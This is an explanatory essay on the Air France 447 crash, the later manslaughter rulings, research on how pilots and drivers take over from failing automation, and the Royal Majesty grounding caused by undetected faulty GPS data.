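A warning replaces the protection, with a synthetic voice repeating "stall". At Mach 0.8, it sounds at an angle of attack only about 1.5 degrees above the normal cruising value, so moderate turbulence can set it off. The crew received a message that protections were lost, but it didn't specify which ones.

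### The first minute

The autopilot's disconnection alarm sounded at 2:10:05, and the flying pilot said "I have the controls". A gust rolled the aircraft 8.4 degrees to the right within two seconds, before he had moved the stick. He countered by moving the stick nearly from stop to stop, and at the same time pulled back. In ten seconds the nose rose to 11 degrees above the horizon. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, which at that altitude it could do only by rapidly losing speed. The stall warning sounded twice, for less than a second each time.

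At 2:10:16, eleven seconds after the autopilot disengaged, the monitoring pilot said "we've lost the speeds", and then "alternate law protections". He had named both the fault and its main consequence. Airbus and Air France had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but neither pilot called for it. Instead, the monitoring pilot read out messages from the fault display in no clear order.

He then noticed the climb and several times told the flying pilot to descend. The flying pilot pushed the nose down, but only enough to slow the climb. At 2:10:36, after 29 seconds of wrong readings, the left-hand speed display became correct again and showed 223 knots, about 50 less than before the climb. By 2:10:49 the pitch had fallen to just above 6 degrees nose-up, and the angle of attack was slightly under 5 degrees. The aircraft was too high and too slow, but it had not stalled.

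Two seconds later the stall warning began again, this time for 54 seconds. The flying pilot set full power and pulled back. Crews had learned to do something similar after a stall warning near the ground, using full power and holding the nose up. But at 37,500 feet the engines have little power in reserve, and he needed to lower the nose. Neither pilot mentioned the warning or the airframe shaking that started soon after it.

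### From the stall to the sea

At about 2:11:06 the speed on the flying pilot's display also became valid, and all three readings agreed on 185 knots. The fault that had made the autopilot disengage had lasted about a minute. For about the next half-minute, the crew had correct speeds and a working stall warning. They did not recover, because the problem by then was the aircraft's movement rather than its speed data.

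| Time | Altitude | Nose above the horizon | Angle of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before 2:10:05 | 35,000 ft | about 2.5° | about 2.5° |
| 2:10:51 | 37,500 ft | 7° | about 6° |
| Top of the climb | 38,000 ft | 16° | 16° |
| About 2:11:45 | 35,000 ft | 15° or less | over 40° |
| 2:14:28 | sea level | 16.2° | over 35° when last valid |

In level flight, the angle of attack equals the angle of the nose above the horizon. When an aircraft is falling, air also comes from below, so the two angles differ. The A330's pilots could see the angle of the nose on their displays, but not the angle of attack. At the end, the nose angle looked like that of a steep climb. At the last recorded moment, the aircraft was falling at nearly 11,000 feet per minute, about as fast as it was moving forward.

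The automatic trim made recovery harder. As the flying pilot kept pulling back, the trim moved the horizontal stabiliser from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute, and the stabiliser stayed there until the impact.

The division of authority between the two pilots also broke down. At 2:11:37 the monitoring pilot said "controls to the left" and pressed the button that gives one stick priority over the other. The flying pilot took priority back almost at once without saying so. Each could take control from the other, an arrangement Tessier and Dehais call competition. Neither could easily see what the other was doing, because the sticks in an Airbus are on the outer sides of the cockpit and do not move together.

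The captain returned at about 2:11:42. He had not seen the climb, and his colleagues told him they had lost control and "tried everything". He did not identify the stall either. The BEA judges that by then only a very determined crew who understood the situation might have recovered.

### Signals that continued after the autopilot let go

When the autopilot disconnected, other automatic functions kept giving the pilots information and guidance, some of it based on the same faulty data. The computers had rejected the speeds, but the fault display left out the most important information, which was that the speeds disagreed. The crew saw a list of consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law, and had to infer the cause. The list also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the main danger.

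The flight director was more actively misleading. Its two crossed bars, on each pilot's main display, show which way to steer. Like the autopilot, the bars need at least two valid speed sources. But the autopilot stays off until a pilot presses a button, whereas the bars return by themselves about a second after two sources agree. On flight 447, they disappeared and came back several times.

The bars also changed their target. Before the fault, they had guided the pilot to stay at 35,000 feet. When they reappeared at 2:10:26, their target was a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, roughly the aircraft's actual rate at that moment. From 2:10:47 the target was 1,400 feet per minute, which the bars showed for nearly a minute while the aircraft entered the stall. Small text on the display indicated the change, but neither pilot read it out.

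The flying pilot kept the nose close to the bar, on average slightly above it, so the BEA thinks he was probably trying to follow it. He may have believed it would keep him at his cruising level. This is an inference from his movements, and it does not explain the first pull, when the bars still had their old target or had disappeared. It does help explain why he kept holding the nose up despite the stall warning. The BEA questions whether the bars should return automatically.

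A small arrow beside the speed scale predicts the speed ten seconds ahead from recent changes in the reading. When the right-hand probe thawed, the reading jumped and the arrow showed a false acceleration, at about the time the long stall warning began. Less than a minute later, the flying pilot said he had the impression that they "have speed", and he moved the engines to idle.

The stall warning was unreliable because its threshold depends on speed. When ice blocked all three probes, the false low speeds raised the threshold to about 10 degrees. The BEA calculates that the early warning should have sounded until about 2:10:15 and again from 2:10:17 to 2:10:19. The pilots instead heard only two fragments, which they could easily have taken for a false alarm.

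The other defect appeared during the fall. The angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to give a reliable value, so if all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the sensors' data as invalid and the stall warning stops. This rule prevents false warnings, but it is based on the assumption that an aircraft with measured speeds below 60 knots is not flying. Flight 447 was so deeply stalled that its measured speeds fell below the limit while it was still at about 35,000 feet.

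Because of the rule, the warning then started when the flying pilot correctly lowered the nose, which made the speeds valid, and stopped when he raised it. The warning started again ten times after 2:11:45, and at least twice he responded by pulling back. This reversal probably confused the captain, who had arrived just as the warning stopped. The reversal did not cause the stall, since the crew had already left the warning unanswered for 54 seconds.

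The sound of an alert for leaving the assigned altitude made all of this harder to interpret. It sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disengagement and the long stall warning, and the crew did not cancel it. One of them pressed a lit warning button at 2:10:47, perhaps to silence the alert, but the correct button was the unlit one beside it.

### Did the crew have a choice?

The crew could not choose when the autopilot handed over control, but they had some choice about what to do next, and doing very little would have been better than what they did. The BEA simulated the flight up to 2:10:54 without any stick movements by the flying pilot. In the simulation, the aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed only slightly. Gentle corrections to keep the wings level and some extra engine power would probably have carried it through that first minute.

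They could also have tried to re-engage the autopilot. Once two speed sources agree, the autopilot becomes available again and the flight-director bars return. The bars returned for about four seconds at 2:10:17 and for about ten seconds at 2:10:26, so the autopilot may have been available then too. But two speeds can also agree because ice has blocked both probes, so a pilot who re-engaged the autopilot would have had to judge for himself whether the speeds were right.

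The unreliable-airspeed procedure avoided this risk. Pilots were to switch off the autopilot, autothrust and flight director, and set a fixed pitch and engine power. An aircraft of known weight flies at a predictable speed for a given pitch and power, neither of which is measured with the pitot probes. Once the flight was stable, the crew would look up more exact values in a table and work out which speed sources had failed. Following the procedure would have removed the misleading bars and given the flying pilot a definite pitch to hold.

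Crews had to take several steps to reach that procedure. Air France had split the Airbus procedure into an emergency part that pilots had to memorise and a checklist for less urgent cases. The emergency part applied only if the fault "dangerously affected" the flight. Crews practised it at low altitude and tended to associate it with avoiding high ground. If they decided the flight was not in danger and went straight to the checklist, they got no reminder to switch off the flight director.

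All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed readings in the simulator during the previous training season. The exercise included no fault messages, but the real event produced many. Neither co-pilot had high-altitude training in the procedure or in flying by hand. The crew therefore had a procedure for the problem but had learned to recognise the problem in a different situation, and startle made it even harder to recognise.

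### Thirteen earlier flights

The BEA compared the accident with thirteen earlier events in which A330s and similar A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. Air France and Qatar Airways had four each, TAM and Air Caraïbes Atlantique two each, and Northwest one. The autopilot disconnected by itself in all thirteen. All the aircraft stayed within their safe limits, and every crew eventually got the autopilot and autothrust back. The longest continuous loss of valid speed was three minutes and 20 seconds, much longer than any on flight 447 before the stall.

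Altitude generally varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. Five crews deliberately descended after a stall warning, one of them by 3,500 feet. This is strong evidence that a crew who suddenly lost the autopilot and the speed readings could recover. Most of these pilots gave priority to the flight path, kept a normal cruising attitude or descended, and waited for the readings to recover.

The BEA found no sign that any of the thirteen crews had applied the unreliable airspeed procedure, even the part they were supposed to know by heart. None appears to have switched off the flight director or set the recommended pitch of 5 degrees. Four crews did not recognise the situation as unreliable airspeed. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, and in a wider set of crew statements many pilots said they had considered it inconsistent with the situation.

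Seven crews re-engaged an autopilot while the speed fault continued. In two cases, it engaged because two speed readings agreed, although both were wrong. On two other flights, the autothrust stayed connected and followed the bad readings, causing engine speed to swing between 48% and 100%. These flights survived, but they show that leaving automation engaged on faulty data was not harmless.

The sample is also limited because the BEA included only events for which it had crew reports and recorded data, and left out others. Thirteen safe outcomes would not be surprising even if the risk were considerable. If one in ten such events ended in a crash, all thirteen would still end safely about a quarter of the time.

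The BEA separately describes a flight that resembled the accident more closely. In November 2003, ice blocked at least two probes on a TAM A330, and both pilots pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. The stall warning sounded several times, and the pilots responded by pushing hard to lower the nose. This kept the altitude change under 600 feet, although the occupants' apparent weight varied over four minutes between nearly twice normal and slightly below zero. The abrupt first pull on flight 447 was therefore not unique, but the accident differed in that the flying pilot kept pulling.

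### The dispute over blame

The BEA investigates to improve safety and leaves legal liability to the French courts, which have disagreed. In April 2023 a Paris criminal court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter. It accepted that there had been errors but found no certain causal link between them and the accident, according to the Hungarian news site 24.hu's *Ítéletet hoztak a 228 ember, köztük 5 magyar halálával járó Air France-katasztrófa* (2026).

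On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the "causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". In her view, the companies could have avoided the accident if they had fully understood how serious the probe failures were.

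According to the Greek news site Thestival's *Καταδίκη σε δεύτερο βαθμό των Air France και Airbus για την συντριβή*, the court faulted Air France for not training its pilots to deal with iced probes and not informing its crews sufficiently. It faulted Airbus for underestimating the failures and not urgently telling the airlines about them. Both companies deny this. The prosecutors had asked for an acquittal at the first trial but a conviction on appeal.

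The history of the probes gives the accusation some support. Airbus had known of problems with this type since at least 2002, according to an investigation cited in Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). In September 2007 Airbus recommended a newer model to airlines, saying it performed better in severe icing, but dropped that claim from a revised notice in November 2008. The manufacturer, Thales, tested both models in early 2009 and found that the newer one did better in the icing conditions Thales could reproduce. Air France modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off. The European regulator, EASA, had reviewed the icing events and decided not to make the change compulsory.

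Air France and Airbus have consistently blamed pilot error. Their best evidence is the thirteen earlier flights, on which other crews met much the same fault and landed safely. But those flights also support the court's reasoning, because the safety case for losing all airspeed readings relied on pilots recognising the fault and using the procedure, and crews repeatedly failed to do so. The BEA criticises the manufacturer, the airline and the authorities for concentrating on the probes and failing to notice this.

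The BEA's crash report and the manslaughter ruling differ on the causes of the accident, but less than Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* suggests. The article describes a gulf between a report that focused mainly on the pilots and a ruling that found a wider chain of causes. Five of the six events in the BEA's summary are things the crew did or failed to do, but its explanation of those events includes the missing high-altitude training, the lack of a clear display of the speed disagreement, and the misleading flight director.

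A causal chain of this kind can show that the companies contributed to the pilots' errors. It does not by itself show that they were "solely" responsible, because the flying pilot's continued pulling was also a cause, and most crews in the same position had not done it. France's National Union of Airline Pilots made a narrower claim when it welcomed the verdict, saying it was unacceptable to blame the pilots alone while ignoring the systemic failures, the Associated Press reports.

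Both companies announced in May 2026 that they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases. Airbus said it wanted the court to re-examine the legal issues. Lawyers thought the appeal could take years, and Alain Jakubowicz, who represents victims' families, told Reuters that another full trial was possible if the court found fault with the ruling.

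## How well do people take over, and how long do they need?

The crew of Air France 447 identified the fault eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected but still lost the aircraft. Bainbridge (1983) had explained why such takeovers are so hard 26 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it can't handle a situation. By then something has usually gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than in ordinary operation but now gets less practice. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

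Operators outside the loop lose both manual skill and knowledge of how the process works. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has only been monitoring may have become a beginner again, and cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections. Knowledge of the process fades because people recall best what they use often.

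The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. In plants under manual control, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once has very little information.

Watching closely would help, but even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm stops working.

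### What "takeover time" measures

A person taking over has to notice that something has changed, understand it, decide what to do, act, and return the vehicle or process to a stable state. These steps can overlap. A driver may brake before knowing why, and a pilot may level the wings before finding out which instrument has failed.

Most experiments with cars report a single number, the takeover time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the time from a takeover request or a critical event on the road to the driver's intervention, which can be braking, steering or pressing a button. It therefore excludes the time the driver then needs to stabilise the car. Some researchers also time the first glance at the road and the moment the hands reach the wheel, which helps to show where a delay occurs.

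### Noticing obvious and subtle failures

In *Automation in General Aviation*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Beringer and Harris (1997) tested 29 pilots of small aircraft in a simulator of a single-engine Piper Malibu. They later tested a group of 24 that included some of the same pilots. They told the pilots the study was about routine autopilot use. Each pilot met four malfunctions, at least 13 minutes apart, during a flight of a little over an hour.

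| Malfunction | Time measured until | Median | Slowest pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A runaway servo rolls the aircraft at 12–15° per second | first response | 3.1 s | 4.9 s |
| The autopilot rolls past its target at 6° per second | autopilot off | 8.5 s | 107 s |
| The nose drifts down at 0.2° per second | first response | 12.5 s | 74 s |
| The attitude indicator drifts and the autopilot follows it | first diagnosis | 34.8 s | 263 s |

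The rows do not all measure the same response, so small differences between them mean little. But the main pattern is that pilots reacted to a violent failure within seconds, while some took more than a minute to react to a gentle one.

The last malfunction in the table is closest to the subject here, because the autopilot was working but its data were wrong. The attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, slowly tilted to show a false right bank of 25 to 30 degrees, and the autopilot banked the aircraft left to correct it. The pilots were looking at the same instrument. On average the aircraft reached 48 degrees of bank, compared with 38 degrees for the runaway servo, even though the servo rolled the aircraft much faster. The pilots leveled the wings well before they identified the faulty instrument, helped by a faint horizon between the cloud layers that they would not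 have seen in thick cloud.

At the time, certification tests for small-aircraft autopilots allowed about one second to detect an obvious failure and three more before the pilot acted. Half the pilots met this four-second limit with the runaway servo, but about a fifth took more than five seconds to switch the autopilot off. With the 6-degree roll, even the 18 pilots whose first action was to disconnect the autopilot took 5.9 seconds on average.

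Some slow responses were deliberate. During the 6-degree roll, ten pilots fought or overrode the autopilot while leaving it connected, and took an average of 26 seconds to disconnect it. When asked about their strategy, five pilots said they would fly through a malfunction while trying to diagnose it. Beringer and Harris point out that some organisations prefer this for mild faults, and that an owner may want to collect symptoms for the repair technician. A long response time can therefore result from a poor decision as well as from noticing the fault late.

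A simple model helps to separate the causes of delay. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review of driver studies, recommends models in which a person accumulates evidence until there is enough to act on. Leaving out the noise, the response time is

*t* = *B* / *v* + *t*₀

where *B* is the amount of evidence the person needs, *v* is the rate at which it arrives and *t*₀ is the time needed to move hands and feet. Take *B* = 3 and *t*₀ = 1 second, both invented for illustration. If evidence arrives at 1.5 units per second, the person acts after 3 seconds. At 0.1 units per second it takes 31. A gentle failure lowers *v*, someone who trusts the machine may have a higher *B*, and a phone in the hand adds to *t*₀.

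### When the machine hides the fault

An automatic system can keep *v* near zero by compensating for a fault. Bainbridge warned that the operator may then see no trend until the process is beyond control, and concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

In the most dangerous malfunction in the FAA simulator, Beringer and Harris made the trim motor run towards nose-down. Trim is an adjustment that holds the nose of an aircraft up or down so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling. At first the autopilot masked the problem by holding the nose up with another control. When it no longer could, the nose dropped steeply. In one flight it was 18 degrees below the horizon within seven seconds of the malfunction starting, and later reached 30 degrees. Thirteen of the 24 pilots came close to hitting the ground or flew too fast, and the simulator froze.

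All the pilots had a warning light, and half also had a warning tone. Of the 13 who failed to recover, seven had the tone. This gives no sign of a large benefit from the tone, though with so few pilots the comparison could have missed a moderate one. Half the pilots did something within about six seconds, so a lack of any reaction cannot explain most of the failures. The tone could alert pilots to a problem with the trim, but it did not indicate the remedy, which was to hold down a switch to interrupt the trim and then pull a circuit breaker to stop it for good. The median time to pull the breaker was 16 seconds.

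The real autopilot that the simulator imitated disconnects itself when the trim runs away. Beringer and Harris removed that function to create a worst case, and some other autopilots of the time lacked it too. The result is therefore evidence for self-diagnosis, although they did not test the same failure with automatic disconnection.

*Simulating automated vehicle take-overs* reports that silent failures affect drivers too, both in how long they take to respond and in how well they control the car afterwards. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who received a takeover request responded 0.58 seconds sooner on average than drivers who had only the road to react to. That figure probably understates the value of a request, because people who never take over have no takeover time to average. Beringer and Harris similarly had to leave three pilots out of their average response times for a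 slow upward drift of the nose, because those pilots never diagnosed it and kept flying by hand against a connected autopilot. For silent failures, the share of people who never respond matters at least as much as the average response time of those who do.

### Why an alarm can go unnoticed

Two of the first 29 pilots in the FAA simulator said they had never heard the trim warning, a steady, high-pitched tone. Beringer and Harris suspected hearing loss, which is common among pilots after years of engine noise.

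People with good hearing also miss alarms, as most operators did in the Toulouse robot experiment. Tessier and Dehais argue that an extra alarm does little against attentional tunnelling, because it gives more information to someone who cannot shift their attention from the task. They also cite a BEA report that attributed more than 40% of casualties in light-aircraft crashes to attentional tunnelling. Investigators usually have to infer from indirect evidence what a dead pilot was focusing on, so that percentage is less certain than the eye-tracking results.

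A machine might be able to detect tunnelling before it hands over control. Tessier and Dehais combined heart rate with measures of gaze, such as how long a person looked at the video image and how many other parts of the display they scanned. The resulting alert level rose during manual control and stayed high for one operator who never understood the conflict with the robot. For another who understood it, the level fell to low within about ten seconds of the conflict ending. The experimenters already knew both operators' states, so these examples show that the idea is workable but not how often such a detector would be wrong.

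### Which flying skills fade

Bainbridge expected both manual skill and knowledge to decay. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested the two separately in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They asked 16 active airline pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flight hours, to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation.

The pilots had kept most of their hand-flying skill. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, but when the pilots flew that way, they strayed off course during the arrival on just one of 48 assignments. They missed assigned speeds by more than 10 knots on 7 of 48, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot. Casner and colleagues describe this as rustiness.

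The pilots did worse on tasks that required them to keep track of the flight. When they had to fly without the computer that normally handles navigation, only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach (an abandoned landing) with no significant error. Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. The pilots could still operate the old radio navigation equipment, but they often failed to check where they were and work out what came next.

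These results somewhat weaken Bainbridge's argument about manual skill, but they may not apply to future pilots. All 16 pilots had learned to fly on basic instruments before they came to rely on automation. Bainbridge worried about later operators who would never have that experience, and Casner and colleagues warn that a change in early training could invalidate their findings.

### Understanding a fault without help from the machine

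Casner and colleagues also gave the same pilots three instrument failures after secretly disabling the system that normally announces them. In the first two, the pilot's own altimeter or heading indicator went wrong while others in the cockpit kept working. In the third, the researchers blocked the system that supplies all the airspeed indicators. Every indicator was then wrong in the same way, so comparing them could not reveal the error, just as automatic voting fails when errors match.

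| | Faulty altimeter | Faulty heading indicator | All airspeeds wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Visibly checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Almost every pilot noticed each failure. With the faulty altimeter, all five pilots who did not look at another altimeter left their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who looked. Checking helped, but it often came too late or did not lead to the right action.

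The airspeed failure shows most clearly the gap between noticing a problem and controlling the aircraft. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the wrong airspeed reading until the stall warning shook the control column. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five added engine power. Half the pilots resolved the problem after no more than two stall warnings, while the other half had between four and 13. All but one eventually diagnosed the fault correctly, though in a real aircraft some might have died first.

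During the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20% of the time when the autopilot was on, compared with 7% when they flew on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more also had more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (a correlation of 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that following the automation closely maintains diagnostic skills. That is plausible, but the same correlation would appear if pilots with weaker skills let their minds wander more, and 16 pilots are too few to tell which explanation is right.

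### Startle and surprise

Startle is a brief, involuntary reaction to a sudden stimulus such as an alarm. Surprise occurs when events don't match expectations, and it can last until the person finds a new explanation. Accident reports often mention the two together, but they call for different remedies. For example, a quieter alarm might reduce startle without reducing surprise.

*Sustained Stall* (Lacagnina, 2012) quotes the BEA as attributing the first hard pull on Air France 447 to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection". The BEA found it harder to explain why the pilot kept pulling. A reflex would not last for minutes. In the Boeing 747 simulator, the airspeed fault came without an alarm, so startle can hardly explain why 15 pilots followed the wrong speed until the stall warning.

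Experiments with cars give a rough measure of how much surprise slows drivers' responses. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded one second sooner on average the second time they had to take over, though practice with the controls may account for part of this gain. Drivers who could anticipate the request, from a schedule or from the traffic, were about half a second faster, but this comparison rests on only a few studies.

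### How long drivers take

The broadest available analysis of this question, by Zhang and colleagues, covers 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Its 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition, range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

It would be wrong to read this as "drivers need 2.7 seconds". The strongest influence was the time budget, the time available before the car reaches an obstacle or the automation reaches its limit. When experimenters compared a long budget with a short one, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average with the long one. A review by Eriksson and Stanton in 2017, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found the same pattern across 25 studies:

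| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Share of the budget used |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 38% |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 51% |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 45% |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 43% |

In an experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took over after 19.8 seconds on average, about a third of the time available. Takeover time therefore depends on how quickly people think they have to act, as well as how quickly they can. Many experiments used urgent situations, so the overall mean depends a good deal on which emergencies the researchers chose.

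Takeover time also depends on what the driver was doing beforehand. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds, while a hands-free visual task added only 0.29 seconds, which suggests that putting the device down causes much of the delay. In a few studies, drivers with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer than drivers who stayed alert. Age had no consistent effect.

Averages are a poor guide to safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers can take much longer than the mean, and that collisions come from those outliers. Suppose takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and a log-normal distribution, which has the long right tail typical of human response times. About 2% of drivers would then exceed a budget of 7 seconds. If a handheld device added 1.33 seconds to the mean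 and the spread grew in proportion, as it roughly does in the data, the mean would still be only 4.3 seconds, but about 10% of drivers would be too late.

### Touching the wheel and driving well

A driver can grab the wheel quickly and still steer badly. The flying pilot on Air France 447, for example, took over quickly but flew badly. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier simulator work showing that takeover time alone does not measure how safe a takeover is, because its quality also depends on mental load and on how well the driver understands the situation. Researchers therefore also measure what drivers do next, such as how sharply they steer or brake and how much room they leave around an obstacle.

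A 2015 review by Radlmayr and Bengler, which Zhang and colleagues also summarise, associated longer time budgets with slower but better takeovers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) reports the same relationship. Drivers who wait may be using the time to look around, so designing to minimise takeover time could encourage hasty reactions.

Different parts of the response also seem to depend on different abilities. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of the situation were quicker to redirect their eyes and press the switch for manual mode. But once the analysis included another factor, awareness did little to improve the prediction of takeover time. Making drivers look up sooner may therefore not make the whole takeover faster.

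Newer work concentrates on the seconds after the driver has taken control, which experiments miss if they end when the driver first touches the brake. For *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), researchers fitted motion sensors to the pedals and steering wheel of a full-scale simulator and recorded how 41 people used them just after a handover. They chose this period because the driver's mental state is still changing quickly and the risk is higher than usual.

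These studies do not establish a single safe takeover time. Radlmayr and Bengler judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. In a later review, Walch and colleagues considered 10 seconds adequate but warned that the driver's state and the traffic could change this. Both figures apply to a driver who is asked to take over and can see the situation through the windscreen. The Boeing 747 experiment showed that a pilot with contradictory instruments may need much longer to diagnose the problem correctly.

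### What helps

Warning people through more than one sense is one of the cheaper improvements. Zhang and colleagues report that, in the few studies that compared them directly, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request. This fits Bainbridge's point that people do not keep watching a display where nothing happens. However, a sound mainly helps people notice a problem sooner, and the runaway trim case shows that this can achieve little when the difficulty is finding the remedy.

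An earlier warning gives more time for the later steps, but it is possible only if the problem is predictable. A car may be able to warn its driver well before the end of a mapped motorway, but an autopilot can't give similar notice when its speed sensors suddenly ice up.

Explaining the cause should help with understanding, though there is less evidence for this. The robot operators in Toulouse responded well to a message that named the cause, but the message also covered their video image. The experiments on instrument failures suggest that naming the cause would help, but they didn't test it. Pilots who had already said aloud that something was wrong still followed faulty instruments, so a message that named the faulty source might have saved them from having to identify it themselves.

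Training has a mixed record. In Beringer and Harris's first group, pilots who had experienced an autopilot failure more recently responded faster to three of the four malfunctions (correlations between 0.38 and 0.54), but in the second group no measure of experience predicted performance. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who said they practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which would teach pilots to recognise little beyond those failures.

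Bainbridge had anticipated this difficulty. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended training general strategies for solving problems. For faults that leave a little time, she also proposed practising responses until they are automatic, so that people can keep the process stable while they think. One such response is setting a known pitch and engine power after losing the airspeed reading. She thought that the most reliable automation might require the most training, because its operators would get the least practice from ordinary work. An airline that judges training needs by how often a failure occurs would conclude that such automation requires the least.

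### From the simulator to the road and the air

Only five of the 129 driving experiments took place in a real car. More realistic simulators did not produce reliably different takeover times, but Zhang and colleagues grouped the five real-car experiments with 40 in moving simulators, so the comparison provides little evidence about real roads.

The fact that participants expect to take over is probably a bigger problem with these experiments than a lack of realism. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes an experiment in which each participant took over nine times, always between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation had started. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), an experimenter told participants to begin a distracting task about a minute before each request, and a countdown then displayed the 4, 8 or 12 seconds they had left.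 Such designs are good for comparing interfaces, but they are much weaker evidence about drivers who haven't had a takeover request in months, especially as a single previous takeover makes people about a second faster. Participants are also often young, and those in the 2026 experiment with pedal sensors were 23 on average.

The experiments can also underestimate how well pilots would do in flight. The FAA simulator did not move, and Beringer and Harris note that pilots in a real aircraft might feel a sudden roll and react sooner. Motion would help much less with a slow drift or a hidden trim fault, so the gap between obvious and subtle failures could be wider in the air than in the simulator. The Boeing 747 pilots had a co-pilot who followed instructions but, by design, offered no advice. A real colleague might have spotted the faulty altimeter.

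Recordings from ordinary driving avoid the artificial setting, but they often contain no takeover request from which to time the driver's response. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* explains that many drivers of partly automated cars take over without being asked. The researchers therefore measure how long before the logged disengagement the driver first acted. This shows how people resume control when they decide to, but not how long a fault had been present before they noticed it.

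## What happens when a system cannot tell that its data are faulty?

After a serious accident, investigators can often work out from logs and recorders how long a fault went unnoticed. One fault went unnoticed for about 33 hours on a cruise ship in 1995, and another for more than five minutes on an airliner in 2014.

In such cases the machine follows its rules correctly but works from a false value. The crew are free to disconnect it at any moment and have no obvious reason to, because the displays look normal. A little algebra shows why. Suppose a controller steers a ship, or adjusts an engine, until the measured value *m* equals a target *r*. If the measurement contains an error *e*, then *m* = *y* + *e*, where *y* is the true value. Setting *m* equal to *r* gives

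*y* = *r* − *e*

The display shows the target value, but the true value is off by the full sensor error. Someone who checks the controller against the same display finds nothing wrong. A more precise controller makes the display more convincing without reducing the error.

### Royal Majesty: 33 hours on a false position

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next evening it ran aground on a shoal about ten nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. Repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

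The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to a loose cable. About 52 minutes after departure, the GPS receiver began to lose contact with its antenna, and it lost contact permanently twenty minutes later. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's compass heading and measured speed. The estimate did not account for the wind and sea, which pushed the ship sideways at about half a knot on average.

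The receiver's self-diagnosis worked. The receiver chirped for one second, showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen, and marked its output as invalid. It also closed a switch meant for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The screen was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat.

The autopilot ignored the invalid mark because two manufacturers had made different assumptions. Raytheon, which built the receiver, relied on the mark to warn other equipment. STN Atlas, which built the autopilot, assumed that a receiver without satellite data would send empty fields or stop sending, so its engineers did not program the autopilot to read the mark. The industry's data standard had no agreed way for such a receiver to report a change to dead reckoning, and Raytheon's unit kept labelling its positions as GPS.

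The autopilot compared the receiver's position with one it calculated itself by dead reckoning, and sounded a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. But the receiver was now also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed data, so the two positions would have agreed wherever the ship went.

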